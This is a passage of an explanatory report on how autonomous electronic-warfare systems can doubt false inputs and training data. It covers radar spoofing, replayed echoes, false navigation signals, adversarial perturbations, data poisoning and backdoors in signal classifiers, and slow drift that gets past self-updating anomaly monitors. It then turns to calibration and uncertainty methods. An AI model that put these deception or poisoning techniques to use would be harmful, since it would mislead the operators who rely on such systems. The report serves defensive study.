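# How an autonomous electronic-warfare system can learn to doubt its inputs and its training

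## What does an autonomous electronic-warfare system take on trust?

Electronic warfare is the use of radio, radar and other electromagnetic signals to sense, disrupt or deceive an opponent, and the defence against such use. The US Department of Defense divides the field into three tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022). Electronic support finds and catalogues both sides' transmissions. Electronic attack degrades or denies the opponent's use of the spectrum. Electronic protection keeps one's own radios and radars working when the opponent attacks them. Attack includes deception as well as jamming with noise; the Congressional Research Service's *Ground Electronic Warfare* describes deceiving, or "spoofing", radars, radios and data links as an ordinary part of the field.

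An autonomous system performs some or all of these tasks with little human supervision. *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* (Haigh and Andrusenko, 2021) gives two reasons for wanting one: decisions are needed faster than people can make them, and there are too many inputs and options for a person to compare. *AI for Electromagnetic Warfare*, by Courtat, Deveraux and colleagues at the French defence company Thales, puts the load on a radar-warfare receiver at up to tens of millions of pulses a second. No one checks those pulses one at a time, so the software's assumptions about them go unexamined unless the software examines them itself.

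### From pulse to response

Consider a single radar pulse that reaches a receiver on an aircraft.

The receiver must first detect the signal. Every receiver contains noise, random electrical power present even when nobody transmits. The signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) is signal power divided by noise power. Engineers usually state it in decibels, as 10 log₁₀(S/N), so the signal has ten times the noise's power at 10 decibels and the same power at 0 decibels. A simple receiver reports a pulse when the power crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets it detect weaker pulses but also makes it report more false pulses caused by noise.

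A receiver also misses pulses when it is tuned to other frequencies. In *The Turing Synthetic Radar Dataset*, Gunn, Hosford and colleagues (2026) simulated almost 3 billion pulses for two receivers. One receives the whole band up to 18 gigahertz at once and averages about 959,000 pulses per recording. The other sweeps the band in slices of 500 megahertz, as many real receivers do, and averages about 30,000 per recording. A system that relies on detection thus assumes that whatever crossed the threshold came from a transmitter. It also assumes that nobody transmitted when it detects nothing, which is seldom a safe assumption.

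The receiver then measures the pulse and reduces it to five numbers, called the "pulse descriptor word": time of arrival, frequency, pulse width, angle of arrival and amplitude. The radar's operators choose its frequency, pulse width and timing, and can change them. The angle of arrival depends on where the transmitter is, but only if the pulse travelled in a straight line, as Gunn and colleagues' simulation assumes. If the pulse bounced off a hillside, the receiver measures the direction of the hillside instead.

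The pulse arrives mixed with pulses from other emitters, which are devices that transmit signals. Deinterleaving sorts this stream into one pulse train per emitter. Older methods tabulate the time differences between pulses, and a difference that occurs many times suggests a radar with that repetition interval. These methods work when radars send pulses at regular intervals, but many modern radars do not. *BladeSEI* (2026), which presents a dataset of radar recordings, describes radars that change their parameters from one pulse to the next. These changes defeat this kind of sorting and can make the number of emitters look larger than it is.

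Neural networks handle irregular pulse timing better, but many assume instead that every pulse comes from one of a fixed set of emitters present in training. Newer designs avoid this assumption by placing similar pulses close together and then counting the groups. Agnihotri and Kaur (2026) tested such a design in *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings*, using 1,849 windows of 256 pulses from the Turing data, with about nine active emitters in each window. Their best version scored 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both splitting one emitter's pulses and merging pulses from several emitters. This is a preprint on simulated signals, so the figure is a rough guide. Still, a score of 0.58 means that many sorted trains contain pulses from more than one emitter, while every later step treats each train as coming from a single emitter.

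The system then identifies the emitter by comparing the pulse train with an emitter library, which stores descriptions of known emitters, or by passing it to a classifier. A classifier is a function that takes measurements and returns a label, usually with a score for each possible label. Engineers fit this function to a training set, a collection of past signals each with its correct label, instead of writing its rule by hand.

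What the system needs at this point is a conditional probability: the probability of one thing given that another is true. Here it is the probability that emitter *k* sent the signal, given measurements *x*. Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(k | x) = P(x | k) · P(k) / Σⱼ P(x | j) · P(j)

P(k) is how likely emitter *k* was before the signal arrived, P(x | k) is how likely that emitter is to produce these measurements, and the sum runs over every emitter on the list. The system takes it on trust that this list is complete. Suppose the list holds two equally common radars, A and B. A would produce measurements this odd once in 1,000 pulses, and B once in 100,000. The formula then gives A a probability of 99%. That figure holds only if no other radar could have sent the signal, yet the signal fits both badly and may have come from a third radar that nobody has catalogued. Courtat and colleagues say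 that conventional classifiers tend to return an answer, sometimes a wrong one, with a misleading level of confidence. Thales sells a product meant to fix this problem, but the example above supports the claim.

A finer form of identification tries to recognize the individual transmitter from the traces that small manufacturing differences leave in its waveform, a kind of hardware fingerprint. *BladeSEI* holds that these traces may be difficult to copy, so a receiver could notice a signal that does not match the transmitter it seems to come from. This assumes that the fingerprint comes from the transmitter and not from the channel, the receiver or the day the signal was recorded.

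A system that has identified an emitter may still not know what its operators want. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (Krishnamurthy, 2020) treats an adaptive enemy radar as a "rational utility maximizer", a device that chooses the best available settings for some goal. An observer who records enough of its choices can infer the goal, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. The method assumes that the radar's choices reveal its goal, but designers can build a radar to hide it. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022) describes how a radar can depart from its best settings, within a fixed limit on lost performance, so that its real strategy explains the observer's data poorly. Air-defence networks already use a cruder form of concealment, which Courtat and colleagues describe as dividing searching, tracking and firing among different radars to delay detection of a shot for as long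 as possible.

The system then chooses a response. It may pick from a handful of stored waveforms or, in the most ambitious designs, build a new one. Either way, it relies on a model of what each technique does to each kind of emitter, and most of that model is extrapolation. In the June 2026 webinar *Cognitive RF Systems*, Karen Zita Haigh, a consultant who has worked on embedded AI for some thirty years, shows a slide that plots nine techniques in six environments. A few of the points are measurements, and the software estimates the rest.

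Finally, the system assesses what its action achieved. In a March 2026 interview on the podcast From the Crows' Nest, Haigh asked "Did my jamming work?" and conceded that the answer is often an educated guess. An aircraft cannot directly measure how well an enemy radar is tracking it. It infers this from what the radar does next, and no one knows for certain until an incoming missile falls into the sea. Jamming may also fail for a mundane reason, such as a faulty device or a misread setting. A system that learns from the effects it observes assumes that its own action caused them and that the opponent is not faking a failure.

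### Programmed and cognitive systems

Most systems in service are programmed. Analysts collect intelligence on enemy radars and jammers, write it into a mission data file, and load the file onto the aircraft. In *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) found that this routine worked well while threats changed slowly, and updates to an aircraft's main software could take months without harming operations. They argue that, against the most advanced threats, detecting a change and devising a response must together take only seconds or minutes.

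The proposed remedy is cognitive electronic warfare, in which systems keep learning after deployment. A system can contain AI without being cognitive in this sense. In the interview, Haigh gives the example of an airport scanner, whose model is built from real passengers and weapons but doesn't change until somebody certifies a new one. She defines a cognitive system as one that predicts the spectrum, makes decisions towards a goal and learns from its own actions, all fast enough to keep up with the mission.

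Many designs fall between the two. Haigh suggests training a deep network before the mission and retraining only its last layer in flight. Haigh and Andrusenko describe an early working example, the Strategy Optimiser from BBN, a company where Haigh once worked. It protects a radio network against jamming. One part picks a countermeasure immediately, while a slower part relearns how well each countermeasure performs. They report that it did well even when it started with no training data.

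In a programmed system, people control how signals the receiver picks up are added to the library. A mistake in the file persists until an analyst corrects it, but an enemy transmission cannot rewrite the file by itself. A cognitive system trains on its own inputs, so a wrong label, or a wrong verdict on whether the jamming worked, also affects later decisions. Partly for this reason, Courtat and colleagues have operators review the new signals that the software has isolated. After the mission, the operators confirm these signals and, where they can, label them before they enter the database. This review gives up some of the speed for which the RAND report favors such systems. It is also difficult to test a system that changes in the field.

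### Why surprise is normal

In her webinar, Haigh compares autonomous electronic-warfare systems with teams of robots. Robots work in a world that engineers have modelled fairly well, where exceptions are rare, but she argues that exceptions are the norm in the radio spectrum. The signals are invisible, they change within milliseconds or faster, and a single transceiver may have more than a thousand adjustable parameters. Modern radars are largely software, so their operators can change how they behave without building new hardware. Haigh and Andrusenko had already concluded in 2021 that a system in the field will meet conditions that no laboratory could have recorded.

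The volume of incoming data does not make up for this, because a classifier needs labelled recordings of the radars that matter. Haigh gives a petabyte a minute as an example of the flow. Courtat and colleagues give about a terabit a second as an upper figure for the stream straight after digitisation, which is more than a hundred times less, so both are best read as orders of magnitude. Courtat and colleagues also list the flaws in the labelled recordings. The receiver has missed an unknown share of the pulses, each interception is shorter than the waveform the classifier has to learn, and other emitters are often mixed in. The problem is worst for the rarest modes. A radar may keep one for wartime, and Haigh warns that such a mode can kill before anyone has recorded it twice. She therefore wants methods that learn from a single observation and use physics and engineering knowledge to fill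 in what the data lack.

The opponent also influences what data get recorded. Tom Stefanick, in Brookings' *Why the AI revolution hasn't swept the military*, contrasts military data with the data of internet companies, whose users provide labelled photographs and preferences in return for a free service. Almost none of those users try to corrupt the data, whereas a military opponent tries to stop the data from being gathered or to make sure that the wrong data are collected.

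Time and computing power are also short. The equipment runs on limited power aboard an aircraft or a drone, often without a link to a larger system. Agnihotri and Kaur's sorter handled about 15,000 pulses a second on their test machine, so a stream of ten million a second would be more than 600 times too fast for it. The neural network took only 12% of the running time, and the grouping step after it took the rest. Haigh disputes the common belief that AI needs a powerful graphics processor and says engineers can fit a model to the device they have. Even so, any check on whether the data is true has to share that device with the work it is checking.

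### Noise, ignorance and deceit

Such a system has two things to doubt. One is the live input, the pulses arriving now. The other is the training or reference data, the recordings and library entries used to interpret those pulses. Data understanding here means judging whether either is true and relevant, as distinct from finding patterns in them. The term has an older, more modest meaning in data mining. In CRISP-DM, a widely used process model from 2000, "data understanding" is the second of six phases, in which analysts collect, describe and explore the data and check their quality before anyone builds a model. Analysts do this once or a few times, whereas an autonomous system would have to do some of it continually, on data that an opponent may have prepared.

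If the system wrongly labels a pulse train as a fishing boat's navigation radar, the cause may be noise. The signal was weak, and its scattered measurements happened to fall closer to the wrong radar on the system's list. Statisticians call the resulting doubt aleatoric uncertainty, and more training does not remove it. The cause may instead be ignorance. The measurements were good, but they came from a warship's radar in a mode missing from the training set, and the boat's radar was the closest match on the list. This doubt is epistemic uncertainty, and training on recordings of the new mode would reduce it. The cause may also be deceit, if the warship's crew copied the boat's signal because they expected someone to be listening. Haigh's webinar uses the presence of an adversary to distinguish cognitive electronic warfare from cognitive radio and radar, which it describes as handling only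 adversity.

The causes can overlap. Flooding the band with a jammer is a hostile act, but it affects the measurements as noise does, and the receiver can detect it. Deception supplies false data meant to be believed, and it often works through the victim's ignorance. A remedy for one cause can fail on another or make it worse. For example, a radar might measure the distance to an aircraft with a random error of 30 metres. Averaging *n* independent readings divides that error by √n, so 100 readings reduce it to 3 metres. If the aircraft sends back a delayed copy of each pulse, so that it appears 500 metres further away, and the radar locks on to the copy, the average of 100 readings is still 500 metres out. The spread of that average still shrinks to 3 metres, so a system that judged its data by spread alone would grow more certain of a position the opponent had chosen.

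## In what ways can its inputs and its training be false?

An aircraft can give a radar a false distance by sending back a delayed copy of the radar's pulse, and a hillside can cause the same kind of error by accident. A radar calculates distance as R = ct/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time the echo takes to return. If an echo bounces off a slope on its way back and travels 300 metres further than the direct path, it arrives one microsecond late, and the radar places the aircraft 150 metres too far away. The measured distance alone does not show whether terrain or an opponent caused the delay. Other evidence might, such as the direction of the echo or the way the error changes as the aircraft moves.

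### Errors nobody intended

Receiver noise makes repeated readings of a steady signal differ, especially when the signal is weak. The false pulses it causes arrive at random moments and seldom form a regular train. Interference from other equipment is less random. When two radars work close together on the same frequency, each receives the other's pulses, and these stray pulses drift across the display because the radars do not share a clock. Weather also causes interference. *JP 3-85*, the US armed forces' 2020 joint doctrine on electromagnetic operations, describes precipitation static, in which charged particles strike an antenna and build up a charge that escapes in a burst.

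Reflections are harder to discard because they resemble real signals. A receiver that picks up one radar both directly and off a hillside registers two pulse trains with the same frequency and pulse width, and may count two radars. The timing reveals the reflection, because each reflected pulse follows a direct one after a delay that changes as the aircraft moves. While the geometry stays fixed, the error is constant, so averaging does not reduce it.

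A faulty sensor can also produce a steady error. If a direction-finding antenna reads three degrees off, it places a radar 100 kilometres away about 5 kilometres to one side, and a hundred readings will all give the same wrong place. The antenna shifts every emitter's bearing by the same angle relative to the airframe, so the error turns with the aircraft. An opponent with one transmitter would struggle to imitate this, because the bearings of everyone else's emitters would have to shift too.

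Reports of faults can be false. The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2026), a manual on updating these systems, covers cases where new data on an aircraft cause the ground test equipment to report a failure that does not exist. Engineers may then tell crews to ignore the report until someone corrects the test software. This is sensible, but a crew used to ignoring the report may also ignore it when the equipment really fails.

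### Signals meant to be believed

US doctrine (*JP 3-85*) defines "electromagnetic intrusion" as deliberately inserting energy into transmission paths to deceive or confuse operators. Unlike a confused operator, who knows that something is wrong, a deceived operator has no reason to stop.

Decoys are the oldest method. Chaff is a cloud of thin metallic strips that reflect radar waves. A corner reflector is a metal shape that sends most of a pulse back towards its source, so a small object can return a large echo. Other decoys fly under their own power or trail behind an aircraft on a cable. In all these cases the pulse reflects off a real object, and the measured distance is correct. The error is in concluding that the object is an aircraft or a ship, so measuring the distance more precisely does not help. The system has to look for a property of the real target that the decoy lacks. Chaff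 slows down soon after release and drifts with the wind, so its Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by motion towards or away from the radar, is much smaller than an aircraft's. Chaff is more convincing near a ship because ships also move slowly.

A receiver that only listens can be fooled by a different kind of decoy, a transmitter that imitates a valuable radar. The receiver may locate the transmitter correctly and find a good match for its signal in the emitter library, even though there is no missile battery beside the transmitter.

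Replayed echoes do not need a physical object at the false position. The usual device is a digital radio-frequency memory, which records a radar's pulse and sends back an altered copy. Besides delaying the copy, the device can shift its frequency, which changes the target's apparent speed. The copy is convincing because of the way a radar recognises its own echoes. The receiver slides a stored version of the transmitted pulse *s* along the received signal *r* and computes, for each possible delay τ,

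y(τ) = Σₜ r(t) · s(t − τ)

The radar treats a peak in y as an echo. Random noise rarely matches the pulse well, so the sum suppresses it. A recorded copy of the pulse matches almost perfectly, so the filter makes it stand out from the noise just as it does a real echo. The copy produces an equally sharp peak, at a delay the opponent chose.

Some forms of replay fill the display with false targets. Others draw the radar's tracking gradually away from the real aircraft, so that no single reading jumps. Replay may leave traces, such as small distortions from the recording, a real echo beside the copy, or a mismatch between the apparent distance and speed. A copy usually arrives after the real echo because the device must receive a pulse before returning it, but some techniques also create false targets in front of the real one.

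False satellite-navigation signals attack the system's knowledge of where it is. Brookings' *AI in the aether* counts false location data for GPS users among the ordinary functions of electronic warfare. A navigation receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. For satellite *i* at a known position sᵢ, the measured range is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where x is the receiver's position and b is the error of its clock. Three coordinates and one clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. A set of false signals that agree with one another gives a solution that fits just as well as the true one. Jamming, by contrast, usually makes the receiver lose its position altogether, which is easy to notice.

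An electronic-warfare system that is wrong about its own position can also be wrong about the enemy's. It can locate a radar by taking bearings from several points along its flight path and finding where the lines cross. If false navigation signals shift every one of those points 2 kilometres east, the crossing also moves 2 kilometres east. The lines still cross just as tightly, so a system that judged the fix by that measure would not detect the error. Evidence of the error has to come from elsewhere, such as accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure the aircraft's motion without radio signals, or a sudden jump in the clock.

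The last kind of false input is aimed at the classifier rather than at the radar or the navigator. An opponent adds a small disturbance δ to a signal x, keeping its size below some limit and computing it so that the classifier f gives a different answer, f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). A computed disturbance can have a much larger effect than random noise of the same power. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 samples by +1 or −1, adds up the results and decides by the total. Random noise of size 0.01 in each sample partly cancels out and shifts the total by about 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.3. A disturbance of the same size whose signs all match the multipliers shifts it by 0.01 × 1,000, or 10, which is about thirty times as much. Real classifiers are more complicated, but small changes can add up in them too.

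*A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) sorts adversarial attacks by their purpose and by what the attacker knows. A "false positive" attack makes the classifier accept something it should reject, such as a harmless signal labelled as a threat, and a "false negative" attack does the reverse. The attacker may want one particular wrong label or any wrong label. The paper tests only attackers with full knowledge of the classifier, on the grounds that their attacks work best, so its setting is closer to a worst case than to a typical one. In the field, an attacker must also transmit the disturbance through the air, where distance and reflections alter it. On a plot of the signal, the disturbance may look like ordinary noise.

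### Old libraries and withheld modes

A library entry that was accurate when an analyst wrote it can be out of date by the time an aircraft uses it. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force unit works to reprogram electronic warfare system on F-16s* (2024), reprogramming against a newly detected signal could take weeks to months during the Cold War because the signal had to go back to a laboratory. The Department of the Air Force now aims to release emergency changes within 24 hours and urgent ones within 72, but it counts from when someone validates the need for a change, which excludes the time before anyone notices that need. Routine updates come about every 18 months, and the manual's supplement for one fighter wing allows another 120 days to load a routine change on all affected aircraft. If nobody gave the change a higher priority, an emitter altered just after one update could stay wrongly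 described on some aircraft for about 22 months.

Reprogramming can also be slower when the people doing it don't own the system. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, the US Air Force unit responsible for such reprogramming, explains in *Dominate the spectrum* that the F-16s promised to Ukraine needed new electronic-warfare data against evolving Russian threats. The Americans doing the work didn't have that aircraft's electronic-warfare system in their inventory.

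When a library is out of date, the system either finds no match or picks the nearest wrong one. The main sign is a poor match, which the Department of the Air Force looks for by "flagging", in two ways. One compares measured values such as frequency and pulse width with the recorded limits for known emitters. The other feeds the measured values into a software model of an electronic-warfare system and examines the response. The model can be more informative, because a value slightly outside its limits may be harmless, while a combination of permitted values may still produce the wrong warning. Analysts then judge whether the new values are a "true capability or mode" of the emitter. Reprogramming centres start work without waiting for that judgement, which saves time but risks preparing a change for something that was never a real mode.

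A library entry can mislead even when a signal matches it perfectly. The same manual sorts systems by their users: red for hostile, blue for US military, grey for other non-hostile military and white for civilian. A white system becomes red if hostile forces adopt it, and a US radar sold abroad becomes both blue and red if the buyer turns hostile. The radar's frequency and pulse width need not change. If hostile forces have adopted a civilian radar, an electronic-warfare system that reads "civilian" from its library has identified the equipment correctly but is wrong about who is using it, and more precise measurement of the equipment will not correct the mistake.

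Opponents also keep some signals out of the library. *JP 3-85* defines wartime reserve modes as characteristics and procedures that are useful if "unknown to, or misunderstood by" opposing commanders before use, but that opponents could counter if they knew them in advance. The word "misunderstood" also covers a mode that somebody has recorded but filed under the wrong purpose. Withholding a mode is a hostile act that leaves the system ignorant, but this report does not count it as deception because the opponent supplies no false data.

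Recording more signals in peacetime does little to fill this gap. Suppose a radar uses ten modes in peacetime and an eleventh only in war. A million more peacetime pulses will improve the description of the ten but include no example of the eleventh. They may even do harm if engineers take high accuracy on peacetime signals as a sign that the library is complete. Nothing in the training data shows that the eleventh mode is missing, and the system first receives it as an unfamiliar live signal.

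### Simulated signals and mistaken labels

Training data has long been scarce in this field. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (Lang, Fu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed more than 600 papers, including work that made up for scarce examples in emitter recognition and radar imaging with transfer learning, which adapts a model trained on one task to another. Engineers can also simulate the signals they lack, but a simulation contains only what its makers thought to include. The Turing dataset, for example, assumes that pulses travel in straight lines, so a sorter trained on it alone gets no practice with reflections from a hillside and may treat them as new emitters on a real flight. The sorter may also have learned patterns that occur in the simulator but not in real radars, in which case it will do better in tests on simulated data than in the air.

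*Operations in deception* (Jacob Simpson, 2020), an essay on the Australian military site The Forge, argues that militaries will train their intelligence systems on simulations that reflect their own assessments and biases, because no real data exist for future wars. An opponent who shapes those beliefs through ordinary deception could therefore lead them to corrupt their own training data. Simpson expects this advantage to fade once fighting starts and the system adjusts to what the opponent actually does, but that recovery depends on truthful feedback, which the opponent has reason to deny. The essay reports no experiment, so it supports the possibility of such an attack but gives little evidence of how often one would work.

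Training labels can also be wrong, and the effect depends on whether the mistakes are random or consistent. Suppose analysts mislabel ten of 100 recordings of radar A. If they scatter the mistakes randomly among nine other radars, the correct label is still the most common one among similar recordings, and a classifier will often learn to recognise A anyway. But if all ten recordings show an unusual mode of A that the analysts took for radar B, the classifier learns to call that mode B. If the same analysts labelled the test recordings, the test will count those answers as correct. Random mistakes tend to make the labels of similar recordings disagree, but consistent mistakes may be discovered only when an independent source, such as a photograph of the site, contradicts the label.

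### Lessons the opponent supplies

In data poisoning, an opponent corrupts training data to change what a model learns. Simpson suggests that this could be done through a cyberattack on the training set. If the system trains on intercepted signals, the opponent could also transmit misleading signals for it to record. The planted examples may make two emitters harder to tell apart, which lowers accuracy and may show up in tests. They may instead create a backdoor, which is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input, and ordinary test recordings do not contain the trigger. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) proposes such an attack on software that recognises how a radio signal encodes information.

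A system that keeps learning in the field gives the opponent another way to deceive it. Many monitoring systems keep a model of normal activity and raise an alarm when something departs from it. If the model updates itself, a slow enough change may never raise the alarm, however large it becomes, because the model shifts with it. Simpson gives an example from computer networks, where an intruder increases his presence gradually until the security software treats it as normal. The weakness is general, but whether the method transfers to radar depends on how the system learns. The drift is visible only if someone has kept an earlier version of the model for comparison.

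False feedback can do similar damage. A radar's operators can pretend that jamming has worked, leading the system to repeat a useless technique when it matters. To do this, they would need some idea of how the system responds. *JP 3-85* uses the term "electromagnetic probing" for transmitting into an adversary's equipment to find out how it functions, so a strange signal may be an attempt to learn how the system works as well as to mislead it.

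### Novelty and falsehood

In early 2022, American F-35 fighters flew near Ukraine and collected signals from air defences. Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded their wing, described one case in Air Force Times' *The USAF sent F-35s to defend NATO. Here's what it learned* (2023). Intelligence placed an SA-20, a Russian surface-to-air missile system, at a site, but the aircraft did not identify it as one. Andrle thought it was "potentially" using a reserve mode that his side had not seen before. The aircraft flagged the object, and personnel updated the data and loaded them back into the jet. Andrle is the only source for this account, and his explanation is a guess. TWZ's *Electronic warfare systems on Ukraine's F-16s getting specially tuned to Russian threats* repeats his words but adds no other source.

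If Andrle is right, the signal was unfamiliar but came from a real missile system, so software that treated unfamiliar signals as fakes would have dismissed a real danger. A replayed echo, by contrast, is false but familiar, because it is a copy of the radar's own pulse, the most familiar signal the radar could receive.

Novelty and falsehood are therefore different properties. A system can estimate how novel a signal is just by comparing it with the training data. Judging whether the signal is false also takes some knowledge of the world outside the recording, because a false signal appears to show something other than what is really there. The two properties also change for different reasons. When personnel updated the library, the SA-20's mode stopped being new to the aircraft, but the update did not change whether the missile system was real.

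A system that uses novelty as its test for deceit can miss most false signals, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 of 10,000 signals are false, and the opponent copies known emitters so carefully that only 5 of the 100 look unfamiliar. Of the 9,900 genuine signals, 990 also look unfamiliar because of new equipment, unusual modes or gaps in the library. An alarm for unfamiliar signals then goes off 995 times, but only 5 of those alarms concern a false signal, and it misses the other 95 false signals. In this example an unfamiliar signal is less likely to be false than a familiar one, at about 0.5% against 1.1%. The alarm mainly finds signals the system has not learned to recognize, which deserve attention in any case, though a careless opponent would produce different figures.

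The table sorts the failures by their cause and by where they enter the system. Steady reflections and constant sensor errors count as ignorance, because a better map or a recalibration would remove them. Erratic reflections and errors behave like noise. A withheld mode appears twice, first as a gap in the training data and later as an unfamiliar input.

| Cause | Live input | Training and reference data |
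|---|---|---|
| Noise | Receiver noise, interference and static; changing reflections; erratic sensor faults | Random labelling mistakes; recordings with missing or mixed pulses |
| Ignorance | Honest signals from new equipment or in a withheld mode; steady reflections; constant sensor errors | Outdated entries; stale user labels; withheld wartime modes; gaps between simulation and reality; consistently wrong labels |
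| Deceit | Decoys; replayed echoes; false navigation signals; computed perturbations | Planted examples and backdoors; false lessons in the field; simulations built on beliefs that the opponent encouraged |

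## Can a signal classifier know that it does not know?

In 2021, US Air Force general Daniel Simpson described a test in which an experimental target-recognition program was right about 25% of the time but reported about 90% confidence. The news site Defense One published his account as *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Engineers first gave the program data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. It performed badly when they then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The article implies that the program worked on images, so this was not an electronic-warfare test, and the figures are Simpson's estimates, given without a sample size. Still, the test clearly shows a program reporting high confidence on a view that its training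 had not covered, even though nobody was trying to deceive it.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of 100 answers given with 90% confidence, about 90 should be right, so Simpson's figures imply a gap of 65 percentage points. To measure calibration over a whole test, engineers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence and compute

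calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |a_b − c_b|

where group *b* holds n_b of the N answers, a_b is the share of them that are right and c_b is their average stated confidence.

A useful measure of doubt must be well calibrated and also higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A program that is right a quarter of the time and always reports 25% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence does not show which quarter of its answers are right.

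Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, had described the same weakness a year earlier. *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing* (Reim, 2020) reports him saying that a program still makes a choice when it meets something unfamiliar, and cannot detect that the choice is "shallow or forced". An ordinary classifier is literally forced to choose, as its formula shows. Whether a program can detect a forced choice depends on what engineers add to it.

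### Softmax and the energy score

The last layer of a neural-network classifier computes a score oₖ for each label it has learned. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(oₖ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ)

Suppose a classifier knows three radars and gives a signal the scores (4, 1, 0). The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the first radar's probability is 54.6/58.3, or 93.6%. A second signal gets the scores (10, 7, 6). Every score is six higher, so every exponential is about 403 times larger. That factor cancels in the division, and the first radar's probability is again 93.6%. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores and discards their overall size. Its probabilities must also add up to one, so it cannot give all three radars a low probability.

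The energy score keeps the overall size:

E = −T · log Σₖ exp(oₖ / T)

T is a scaling constant that engineers usually set to 1. With T = 1, the first signal has an energy of about −4.07 and the second about −10.07. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2026) explains that less likely data tend to have higher energy. On that basis, the first signal is more suspicious, although softmax gives both the same confidence.

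Bayes' rule loses the same information when it assigns 99% probability to a radar that fits the signal badly. The sum in its denominator is the total probability of receiving such measurements from anything on the list. A very small sum is a warning that nothing on the list fits well, but dividing by the sum removes that warning. The energy score is the negative logarithm of the corresponding sum in softmax.

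The comparison is imperfect because a network's scores are not true log-probabilities. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the softmax output, so adding six to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore does not guarantee that familiar signals get low energy. They often do, but engineers have to test this on the kinds of signal they care about.

### Comparing several networks

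A single network does not show how far its answer depends on chance in its training. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task. The system averages their predictions,

P(k | x) = (1/B) · Σ_b P_b(k | x)

where B is the number of networks, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of doubt.

A Bayesian neural network gets a similar spread of answers from one network. Each weight has a probability distribution, often a bell curve with a learned mean and width, instead of a single value. The system draws several sets of weights, makes a prediction with each and averages the results.

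Either method can split the total uncertainty into an aleatoric part, caused by noise, and an epistemic part, caused by ignorance. The split uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which is 0 bits when the prediction is certain and 1 bit when it is evenly divided between two labels. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the entropies of each network's prediction, and the epistemic part is the difference between the two.

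If two networks each assign 50% to radar A and 50% to radar B, their average is also 50–50, and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. All of it is aleatoric, because each network's own output is split evenly. If one network instead assigns 100% to A and the other assigns 100% to B, the average is still 50–50, but the whole bit is epistemic. Only the disagreement between the networks distinguishes the two cases.

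This split works only if the networks disagree where their training data are thin. Networks with the same design, trained on the same recordings, may all assign a radar mode withheld from training to the same wrong emitter, and the epistemic part will then be close to zero.

Yang and Sahay (2025), in *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification*, tested an ensemble of 15 networks that recognise how a radio signal encodes information. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. One dataset was synthetic and had 11 types of modulation; the other had 24 types recorded over the air, at signal-to-noise ratios down to −20 decibels. Yang and Sahay compared the ensemble with a single network and a Bayesian network, partly by their Brier scores:

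Brier score = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₖ (yᵢₖ − pᵢₖ)²

Here yᵢₖ is 1 for the true label of signal *i* and 0 for the others. The Brier score penalises confident errors heavily. With two labels, a classifier scores 1.62 if it gives 90% probability to the wrong one, 0.5 if it splits the probability evenly, and 0.02 if it gives 90% to the right one. The ensemble had the lowest Brier score throughout and the highest overall accuracy. The Bayesian network's accuracy fell sharply on the over-the-air data.

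Yang and Sahay also conclude that the Bayesian network was overconfident when it was wrong, because the confidence intervals around its predictions had almost no width at −10 decibels. That conclusion is less secure, because a narrow interval shows that the sampled predictions agree, but they may agree on a confidence of only 40%. The same network gave fewer answers above 80% confidence than the other two models, which Yang and Sahay describe as underconfidence. In heavy noise, consistently low confidence would be correct. Their formula for the interval's width also divides the variance between networks by the number of networks, so going from 15 networks to 60 would halve the width even if the networks disagreed as much as before. The Brier scores are better evidence because they compare the predictions with the true labels.

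These results mainly concern noise. An ensemble of 15 networks also needs about 15 times the computation of one, on equipment that may already have trouble keeping up with the pulse rate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to reduce that computation, such as removing redundant networks, having networks share parts, or training one network to imitate the ensemble.

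### Belief left on "unknown"

Evidential classifiers estimate uncertainty in a single pass through one network. In the common version, the network produces an amount of evidence eₖ, zero or more, for each of K labels. The system then computes

S = Σₖ (eₖ + 1), bₖ = eₖ / S, u = K / S

The belief bₖ is the share assigned to label *k*, and u is the share left for "unknown". The shares add up to one.

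With three radars and evidence (9, 9, 9), S is 30, each radar gets a belief of 0.3, and 0.1 is left on "unknown". With evidence (0, 0, 0), S is 3 and all the belief stays on "unknown". To turn either result into ordinary probabilities, the system would divide the unknown share equally, giving each radar one third. In the first case there is plenty of evidence but it conflicts, while in the second there is none. Gao and colleagues call uncertainty from conflicting evidence "dissonance" and uncertainty from missing evidence "vacuity".

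Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, apply a related method to radar pulses. ELC stands for Evidential Lifelong Classifier. It uses Dempster–Shafer theory, an older theory of evidence, and compares each signal with 20 learned prototypes for each class, which are typical points in the network's internal description of signals. A prototype at distance *d* gives a support of

s = a · φ(d)

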